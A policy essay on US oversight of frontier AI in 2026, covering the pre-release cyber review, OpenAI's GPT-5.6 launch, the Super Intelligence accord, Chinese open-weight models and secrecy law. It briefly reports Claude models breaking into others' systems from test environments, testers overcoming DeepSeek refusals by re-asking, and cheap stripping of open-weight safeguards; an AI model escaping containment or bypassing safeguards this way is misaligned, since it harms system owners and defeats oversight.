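The text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a review, which works in four steps:

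1. Officials develop a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and decide the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and others.
3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners".
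4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Only hacking ability counts towards the finding, so a model that was poor at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological weapon would not be covered. The 30 days precede the release to trusted partners, not the release to the public, and nothing in the order lets officials postpone a general release. Read literally, the order gives the government an early look at the model and a say in who the first customers are.

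Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, interprets this as rejecting an "FDA for AI". But it argues that the same section creates the government benchmark a mandatory system would need to show that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

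The disclaimer applies only to section 3, and the order's general provisions leave every agency's existing legal powers in place, including the Commerce Department's control of exports. Commerce used that power against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue officials for keeping a model longer than 30 days.

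### GPT-5.6 and the green light

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready before the government review was ready. It had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met people at the White House in early June. The company thought it might have to stagger the release, but according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it did not expect the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to about 20 partners.

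That launch took place on 26 June. OpenAI described it as a limited preview at the government's request, for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". This is a milder condition than government approval of each customer, because a company can tell officials whom it has chosen without asking their permission. OpenAI also wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", since it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend networks.

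Officials cleared the model on 7 July, and OpenAI released it to everyone two days later. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) quotes Altman describing a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. OpenAI called the result a green light.

Whether OpenAI had a real choice depends on why it agreed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, treats the export order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other lab. The timing fits, because Anthropic's best models were still off the market when OpenAI accepted the limits. But according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's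 shutdown. OpenAI was therefore probably willing to give officials a preview anyway, but it is much less likely that it would have accepted a list of 20 customers if it had thought refusal was safe.

No framework existed yet, so officials had no written test for the model to pass. On the day of the preview, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get licensed. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS reproduced.

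### The unpublished framework

The White House finished its framework by the 1 August deadline but declined to publish it. Constantin notes in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw a draft. Officials presented the final version to invited companies on 4 August and, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), did not let anyone scan or photograph it. The companies have been working largely from memory.

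Most of what outsiders know comes from people at those meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, though neither criterion has been defined yet. During the 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. Officials from several agencies carry out the review and have asked companies to submit models as close as possible to the versions they plan to release.

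The framework excludes open models, which leaves out the Chinese developers whose progress alarms Washington most. A voluntary scheme could hardly have reached them anyway. A source in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) says the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which China does not care about. Some American companies may also stay out. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports a worry that firms outside the briefings will not take part because they don't know what they would be joining.

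In practice the reviews have moved to the Commerce Department, which has the strongest means of enforcing them. The order gave the NSA the central decision and Commerce only a consulting role. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October Commerce was managing the reviews and had applied them to top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Commerce therefore examines a lab's new model and can also order the lab to stop foreigners from using it.

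### The accord, the task force and the threat

The administration's next step looked much lighter. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line that leaves room to turn the steps into law later.

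NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities* (2026) points out that the accord sets no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, thinks it will still have force. He and other officials told Curi that outside audits and direct reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law. A listed company that hid a bad audit from investors could face lawsuits, which gives Google, Meta, Nvidia and, since November, Anthropic a reason to be careful. But securities law protects shareholders, and a model can endanger the public without hurting the share price.

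On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Kupor, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic. The force first met on 15 October and has a 120-day term. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, Michael's job is to develop ways for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

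The day after that meeting, Michael gave an interview to the technology publication The Information. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he agreed, when asked, that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line. He also mentioned enforcement by the Justice Department and cited the June order as proof that officials would act. He said Anthropic was under controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw a jailbroken model. According to the Korean broadcaster SBS, he also compared labs asking for regulation to drunk drivers who want somebody else to stop the car.

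Michael belongs to the part of the administration that distrusts regulation, and Curi describes him and the former White House adviser David Sacks as wary of rules that might slow the labs. His threat is consistent with that view, since export controls let officials act when they choose, whereas a statute would require them to explain their decisions.

The accord gained deadlines on 3 December, after the task force met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor in place by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They only "aim" to have a first board committee review by that second date. These promises concern the companies' own procedures, and none requires the government's consent to a release.

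### Scoring the system on the four marks

| Mark of a licence | The June order as written | Practice by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Permission** | Not needed | Needed for GPT-5.6; probably expected of other leading closed models |
| **Criteria** | A classified threshold for which models the review covers, and no standard for passing it | Unpublished, with key terms undefined |
| **Consequences** | None | Export controls, which Commerce used once and a senior official has since threatened |
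| **Appeal** | None, and no enforceable rights | None within the review |

The evidence that labs need official permission to release a model comes mostly from GPT-5.6. Google's model also went through a review, but officials can review a model without being able to block its release. The case for calling the system a licence would be much weaker if a leading lab released a model against officials' wishes and faced no consequences.

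If the NSA published its threshold, developers would know which models officials examine, but they still would not know what a covered model must do to pass, such as how many attempts to bypass its safeguards may succeed. Drug companies, by contrast, know both that they need approval and what evidence they must provide to get it.

Labs have no appeal because the process is described as voluntary. If officials ask a lab to wait, they make no formal decision that a court could review. A lab therefore has more protection against an export order, which it can at least challenge, than against a request backed by the possibility of one.

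These gaps would affect a smaller American lab more than they affected OpenAI. Suppose a lab that never attended the White House briefings finishes a strong coding model early in 2027. It can find out whether the model is covered only by asking the NSA. If the answer is yes, it hands the model over. If officials then want another month, the lab has no published limit to cite and no office to complain to. OpenAI could rely on income from its existing products for thirteen days, but a start-up with one product and a few months' money might not survive a long delay.

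The system has the two features of licensing that give officials power over developers, permission and consequences, but lacks the two that protect developers from officials. "De facto licensing" is a fair description for the leading closed models, although it makes the arrangement sound slightly better than it is.

### Arguments over the review

Even the system's critics mostly accept that governments should examine some models before release. De Mooy (2026) concedes this at the start of *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, because governments have reviewed dual-use technology for decades. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

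The July attack on Hugging Face showed that the hazards are real. Anthropic has since reported four cases of Claude models getting into other people's systems from test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Meta has disclosed a testing incident of its own. But these incidents took place while companies were testing models, and the framework asks for models that are nearly ready for sale, so its review would come too late to prevent them. Michael's early-warning scheme suits the problem better.

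Speed is a stronger argument. Kupor thinks the worst course would be to base rules on a fixed state of knowledge, and the history of thresholds partly supports him. Several laws and bills have set thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold is 10²⁶ in the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act and 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act. A developer can calculate training compute before training begins. But as De Mooy explains, more efficient algorithms and extra training at the end can make a model far more capable without pushing it over the threshold. She recommends keeping a simple public screen and giving officials authority to update it, which would answer most of Kupor's objection.

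Officials also have good reason to keep the cyber tests secret. A lab that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and an attacker could learn which techniques worry the government. These risks justify hiding the tests, but not necessarily the criteria. De Mooy points to encryption, where export rules published the key lengths that triggered controls while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. Secrecy also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that a federal store of sensitive details about models would attract hackers.

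The most serious objection concerns favouritism. About 100 organisations had approved early access by August, and nobody had published how they qualified. The Center for American Progress imagines a president granting early access to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic one, or holding back one company's model while clearing a competitor in which his family had invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened, and the restrictions on OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms, suggest that officials were not simply rewarding friends. But outsiders could not tell if they were, because a delayed company would get no explanation, whether the reason was political or legitimate.

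The review also has no statute behind it. Writing in Just Security, Heath argues that courts would immediately block a mandatory permit system that lacked plausible authority from Congress. The administration has avoided that test by not making the system mandatory. De Mooy would keep the review but add the usual protections: a time limit, release by default when it expires, written reasons for any restriction, and an appeal to a different authority. None of these would require officials to reveal test questions, and I find it hard to see what the government would lose except its freedom to decide case by case.

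### Bills in Congress

Several proposals would replace discretion with law. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, argued for it in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, still a discussion draft in July, would add transparency duties, independent audits and security tests. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders when a serious incident is reported. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require some models to be evaluated before deployment.

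The Center for American Progress also mentions an AI Kill Switch Act as an early attempt at the problem. The Center wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Congress would formally grant a power that the executive now exercises on uncertain authority, in return for limits on its use.

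Some senators have written to the administration asking for details of the framework. The think tank wanted hearings in the autumn or, failing that, at the top of the next Congress's agenda. Bills that have not passed when that Congress takes over in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The task force's 120 days end in mid-February. Kupor has suggested it may recommend dividing AI regulation among existing federal agencies, which would leave Congress to decide whether any of them should have the power to stop a release.

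## Openness: publication, open weights and sale abroad

The White House review excludes every model that anyone can download, and in 2026 Chinese labs published the best of those models. American officials have therefore had to consider whether to oppose openness or encourage their own labs to adopt it. Openness can mean publishing methods, publishing weights or selling hosted access to customers in any country.

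### Three kinds of openness

| Practice | Who gains commercially | What a rival state gains | Can the lab undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Publishing methods** | The whole field, including competitors; the authors gain reputation and recruits | Ideas, which it can use if it has the chips and engineers | No |
| **Publishing weights** | Users and the cloud companies that host the model; the lab, if it can sell something alongside | The finished model, with safeguards it can remove | No |
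| **Selling hosted access** | The lab and its cloud supplier | Answers, which it can use or distil | Yes, but it cannot recover answers already given |

A rival can gain a great deal from a single published result. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts how American physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German physicists got the measurement wrong, turned to heavy water and never had enough of it. AI labs publish comparable details in technical reports, though a lab that reads one still has to buy the computing power and repeat the training.

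Published weights save a rival that expense. Users also benefit because the developer no longer controls the model. Britain's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model, and rely on it without worrying that the supplier will change it. The lab has to earn money in other ways, such as hosting the model itself or charging large companies for a licence.

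Hosted access brings in revenue directly, but the provider can cut it off, as foreign customers saw in June 2026 when Anthropic shut off Fable. At a G7 lunch that month, according to National Law Review, President Macron told President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that a country able to "turn off the switch" overnight would damage its own AI companies as well as the economies that rely on them.

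### Two arguments about openness

The argument that openness wins the competition has four steps. A model that people can download and adapt spreads faster than one they have to rent. Developers then build products on it, so it becomes a standard. Outside researchers find its faults and improve it for free. Foreign companies and governments come to depend on the country that supplies it, which gives that country influence.

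Opponents of open weights argue that publishing them gives a rival state, for free, a model that a lab spent heavily to develop. The rival can strip out the safeguards and use the model for hacking or weapons research, and so can criminals. The lab's country loses its lead and faces better-equipped enemies.

Both arguments leave out who is ahead. If the leading lab publishes its best model, every rival catches up at once. If a lab several months behind publishes, the leader learns little, but the lagging lab may win users it could never have won by selling. The size of the gap between American and Chinese models therefore matters to both arguments.

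### How far behind Chinese models are

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, CAISI (2026) used item response theory, a method from exam design, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. The method assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. CAISI fitted all the results together to give each model a single score, on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

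V4 scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. Much of the difference between these figures and CAISI's came from the choice of tests. V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96% on a public set of science questions, but they scored 44% and 78% on CAISI's unpublished programming test. Labs can tune their models to public tests, even without meaning to, so the unpublished tests are better evidence. CAISI works for a government with a stake in the answer, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, and its British counterpart also found a lag.

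Later measurements cover GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, open-weight models from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). A July assessment by CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model from December 2025 in overall ability and to one from February 2026 in hacking. For GLM-5.3, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) cites an estimate from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

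| Chinese model | Tester | What it measured | Lag behind American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** (April 2026) | CAISI | Five fields combined | About 8 months |
| | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| **GLM-5.2** (June 2026) | CAISI | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| | CAISI and AISI | Hacking skills | About 4 months |
| | AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
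| **GLM-5.3** (August 2026) | Epoch AI | General ability | 6 to 7 months |

The lag in hacking has shrunk. AISI put it at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in mid-2026. But a model can come close on short tasks and still fall well short in a full attack. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered the newest model from Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, whereas the best American models did so on an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, and the American models completed 28.5.

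The overall gap between American and Chinese models may be growing again. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that it could reach nine months, because Chinese labs were finding it harder to rent advanced chips abroad and American labs had strengthened their defences against distillation. On one widely used index, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47, although a recent change to the index's method had slightly disadvantaged Chinese models.

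All these estimates convert test scores into months, so a Chinese lab can improve steadily and still fall further behind if American labs move faster. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that many Americans nevertheless think China is about to win because they mistake its ambitions for achievements. The evidence supports a lag of roughly half a year, short enough that Chinese open models are useful to almost any company.

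### Adoption and dependence

Chinese models handled about 60% of the text that American companies processed through OpenRouter in July 2026, up from under 10% a year earlier, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many competing models. According to National Law Review, Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded more than a billion times and are the base for roughly 40% of new adapted models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

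These figures are a poor guide to the whole market. OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around on price, and it misses companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and anyone running a downloaded model on their own servers. Revenue looks very different, with China's six leading AI companies together earning about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

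In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees collected documents from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool and built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), all three companies chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, and American models can cost up to 30 times more per token. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer support, but *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its use of Chinese open models is "limited".

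The price difference depends heavily on which American model one compares. CAISI found only one American model about as capable and as cheap per token as V4, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53% less to 41% more. Many companies are probably paying for more ability than they need. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) argues that most corporate work does not require the smartest model, so a six-month lag loses Chinese labs few ordinary customers.

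The chairmen compare Chinese models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They are right that a model is harder to trace, because companies can rename it and build it into other products. But by their account a company can replace a model in months, and Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese ones. A Chinese supplier also cannot switch off a model that an American company has already downloaded, so the company depends on the supplier for the next version. The chairmen note that some new Chinese licences make large commercial users negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

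Chinese models have gone further towards becoming a standard abroad. According to National Law Review, the United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Qwen, and Singapore moved its flagship model to a Qwen base. American models still underlie more than a third of such national projects built on open models.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, believes that China's open models create a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage", according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*. It argues partly that wide use in Chinese factories and logistics produces data that improves the models. That may be true inside China, but a developer gets no data from a model that a foreign company runs on its own server.

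Outside scrutiny of open models helps users less than advocates of openness suggest. Researchers can run experiments on published weights that hosted access does not allow, and AISI uses such weights for some of its safety work. But nobody can find a hidden flaw just by reading the billions of numbers that make up a model. The chairmen warn that ordinary evaluations may miss unsafe behaviour in Chinese models. Uren replies that this is true of any AI system, and that companies should take precautions whatever a model's origin. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted.

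### American open models

American labs publish some weights. Meta began releasing its Llama models in 2023, and OpenAI released two smaller open-weight models in August 2025. The House chairmen conclude that the United States still has no open alternative at the price and performance companies want.

The chairmen propose a national open-weight initiative, which Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* describes as combining public computing power, shared testing facilities and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. The last item would in effect license distillation, which the same report condemns when Chinese labs do it without permission. This could produce good open models cheaply, but OpenAI and Anthropic would be helping competitors undercut them, so the chairmen would need to offer the labs some reason to agree. The Star's *Congress advances new bill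 to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that Congress is also considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

Releasing the weights of an American model only as good as GLM-5.3 would give almost nothing to the Chinese government, which can already download GLM-5.3. The argument that open weights help a rival therefore applies strongly to Claude Mythos but weakly to a model meant to compete with Qwen. Washington can support open models weaker than China's best without giving away much, although such models would not win customers who want the best open model.

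### Misuse

Open-weight models benefit criminals whichever country the models come from. AISI found that safeguards barely slowed its tests of recent open models. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. The House chairmen estimate that removing a published model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. They also cite public reports that someone who broke into several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

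A lab that publishes a dangerous model can control only the timing of its release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai announced it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During the delay it tested the model with security partners, and then it published the weights. The chairmen say that in September an American developer judged Z.ai's newest open model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. Five months earlier, Anthropic had shown Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

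AISI treats that interval as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The misuse argument is therefore sound, but Washington cannot act on it by keeping American models closed, because that gives defenders only a few months if a Chinese lab then publishes a similar model.

### Where a control on weights can act

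The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration stopped enforcing in May 2025, required a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Officials would normally refuse licences for countries outside a short list of allies. The rule exempted any model that its developer had "published", according to the text quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*. This exemption follows from export law's general exclusion of published information. It is also practical, because officials cannot control the export of a file that thousands of people already have.

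CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argues that the exemption for published weights gave other countries a reason to publish their models, because the rule also covered weights that foreign developers trained on American chips. National Law Review points out that the rule's text is still in the regulations, so Commerce could start enforcing the weight controls again without writing a new rule.

Before a Chinese lab publishes a model such as Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the weights are on computers in China, but American officials can restrict the chips the lab needs to train it. American rules cover most of the best chips, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule against Chinese companies using them remotely in other countries. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, which suggests that this kind of control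 has some effect.

After the lab publishes a model, officials can still regulate the American companies that host it. An essay in Lawfare describes an executive order under consideration that would make these companies liable for hosting Chinese models. It also describes a proposal to add Moonshot to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and over 230 other organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions. Being on the Entity List limits what a lab can buy, but Zhipu kept publishing models while it was listed. Officials can also control federal purchasing, and an order made public in October 2026 bars DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems.

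These measures would not stop a manufacturer in Ohio that has already downloaded the weights from running them on its own server, unless Congress made that illegal and someone inspected the server. They would have no effect on a hacker in another country. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The strongest chokepoint is an unreleased model held by one American company, though the leading American labs already keep such models to themselves.

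### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States has tried to control the spread of software before. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption programs as munitions, so exporting one required a licence, and companies often sold weaker versions abroad. The rules restrained companies, which had sales to lose, but did little to stop individuals. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon spread around the world. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Supporters later exported the program's code legally by printing it in books, which the rules did not cover, and scanning the pages in Europe.

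Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in *Bernstein v. United States*. He had written an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish it as a paper and as source code. He argued that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it occurs. A federal district court agreed in 1996, and three judges of the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the result in 1999 for source code, which people read as well as run. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Mark and Scher stress that the case left no binding precedent.

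By then foreign companies were selling strong encryption, so the controls mainly cost American companies sales. The June 2026 shutdown of Fable briefly recreated that situation. Another Lawfare essay recounts that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the shutdown and marketed it as accessible without borders.

A control on unreleased frontier weights would hold better than the encryption rules did, at least until a foreign lab published something comparable. Very few organisations have the money and computing power to produce such weights, whereas a mathematician can write an encryption method on a few pages and anybody with a home computer can use it. The government also has a stronger reason to control weights, because a model with strong hacking skills helps attackers as well as defenders, while encryption mostly protects its users.

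### Whether weights are speech

If model weights count as speech, the First Amendment limits the government's power to stop an American from publishing them. An essay in Lawfare argues that weights are not speech, because people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights work only as instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms behind a model but probably not its weights.

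The opposing case, in a separate Lawfare essay, is that a language model is a model of expression and has a strong claim to be "pure speech" itself. Under that view, the government would have to meet strict scrutiny, the hardest test in constitutional law. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) also argues for protection, partly on the basis of a right to information.

The case against First Amendment protection is more accurate about the weights themselves. Nobody learns an idea by reading the numbers, and training sets most of them without any person choosing them. But the case for protection also rests on the rights of American readers. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. A ban on downloading Chinese models would raise a similar question, even though a lab in Beijing has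 no First Amendment rights.

Treating model weights as speech would not guarantee developers the right to publish them. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. A court could treat a model with strong hacking abilities the same way. Mark and Scher think that a licensing system for releases could survive if Congress authorised it and built in procedural safeguards, but that secrecy orders on AI research would face a much harder test. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes including First Amendment protections in any licensing scheme, because whether weights are speech is unsettled. That seems prudent, since the protections would make the scheme fairer to developers even if courts decided that weights were not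 speech.

### Whose strategy Chinese open weights serve

The House chairmen describe Chinese labs' open releases as deliberate state policy. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have written about combining cheap exports with an ecosystem that users find hard to leave. State funds and subsidised computing help the labs absorb heavy losses while giving their models away.

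The labs also have commercial reasons to release their weights, with or without a government plan. A Chinese company that is little known abroad and lacks the chips to serve millions of foreign customers can reach them by letting them run the model on their own machines. It can then sell hosting, support or licences to some of them. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds several such strategies among Chinese developers and doubts whether they will last. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot attached custom licence terms to Kimi K3, which suggests that the company wants to be paid.

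Open release clearly serves the Chinese state's ends, but a private lab is an instrument of the state only if the state can direct the release and the lab cannot realistically refuse. Beijing has influence over the labs through subsidies and its wider powers over Chinese companies, but a subsidy for something a lab already wanted to do is weak evidence that the state is directing it. So far the government's wishes and the labs' commercial interests have mostly coincided. Restricting foreign access to the best models, as Beijing has reportedly considered, would bring them into conflict. A lab that then withheld its weights, and lost the foreign users it had gained by publishing them, would be acting on the state's orders.

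## Secrecy and the protection of what labs know

The leading American labs keep the weights of their best models private and publish little about how they trained them. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld a scientific discovery after consulting the US government. Whether secrecy gives a government any power over a lab depends largely on who has the right to end the secrecy.

### Trade secrets, classification and voluntary withholding

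A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable care to protect. A lab's training methods usually qualify. The law punishes people who steal a trade secret, but a competitor that works out the same method on its own may use it.

Classification is an official's formal decision that disclosing something would damage national security. The information may then be seen only by people who need it for their work and hold a clearance, which the government grants after investigating their background. Under the rules President Obama set in 2009, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. What a lab discovers with its own money and computers is normally outside this system unless the lab was working on a classified contract.

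A lab can also withhold information because it thinks publishing it would be dangerous. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) omits passages that would have helped people misuse the company's models, along with some commercially sensitive details. The company gave the full text to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and asked whether the cuts were appropriate.

| | Trade secret | Classified information | Voluntary withholding |
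|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides?** | The company | An authorised official | The discoverer, sometimes after talking to officials |
| **Who may know?** | Anyone the company trusts, usually under a confidentiality agreement | People with a clearance and a need to know | Anyone the discoverer chooses |
| **What is the penalty?** | Damages, and up to 10 years in prison for theft, or 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government | Loss of clearance, and up to 10 years in prison | None for the discoverer, though an employee who leaks may lose the job or face a lawsuit |

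### "Born secret" and the *Progressive* case

Information about nuclear weapons is an exception to the rule that an official must decide to classify something. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data. It covers all information about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the enriched uranium and plutonium they need, or using those materials to generate energy. This information is secret until the government releases it, no matter who created it. If a physicist worked out a new bomb design at home, the design would be Restricted Data before any official had heard of it, so lawyers call such information "born secret". Passing it on with intent to harm the United States can bring life imprisonment, and the attorney general can ask a court to stop its publication.

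In 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had never had access to classified material. He had interviewed scientists, toured weapons plants and read what was publicly available. Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction in March. He accepted that wrongly blocking the article would seriously infringe freedom of the press, but thought that wrongly allowing it might help to cause a nuclear war.

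The government's case fell apart within six months. A researcher helping the defence found reports with comparable details on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where they had been since officials declassified them by mistake. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons. The government then dropped the case, and Morland's article appeared in November. The appeals court never ruled, so it remains unsettled whether the First Amendment allows the government to use the born-secret rule to silence someone who used only public sources.

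A rule of this kind would be much harder to write for AI. Bomb design is a narrow subject with few civilian uses, whereas AI is dual use, so a definition broad enough to catch the dangerous methods would take in a large part of computer science. Morland's article also shows how difficult it is to keep an idea secret once its parts are public. Nobody can deduce a model's billions of trained weights from published papers, so secrecy can protect a lab's weights for much longer than the ideas behind them.

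### Secrecy orders and the cryptographers

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private inventors through the patent system. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year and the office can renew it. Inventors can claim compensation for the lost use of the invention, but those who disobey can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. Around 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years, most of them on work the government paid for. The act has little effect on AI labs, because a lab that keeps its training methods as trade secrets never files a patent application for officials to review.

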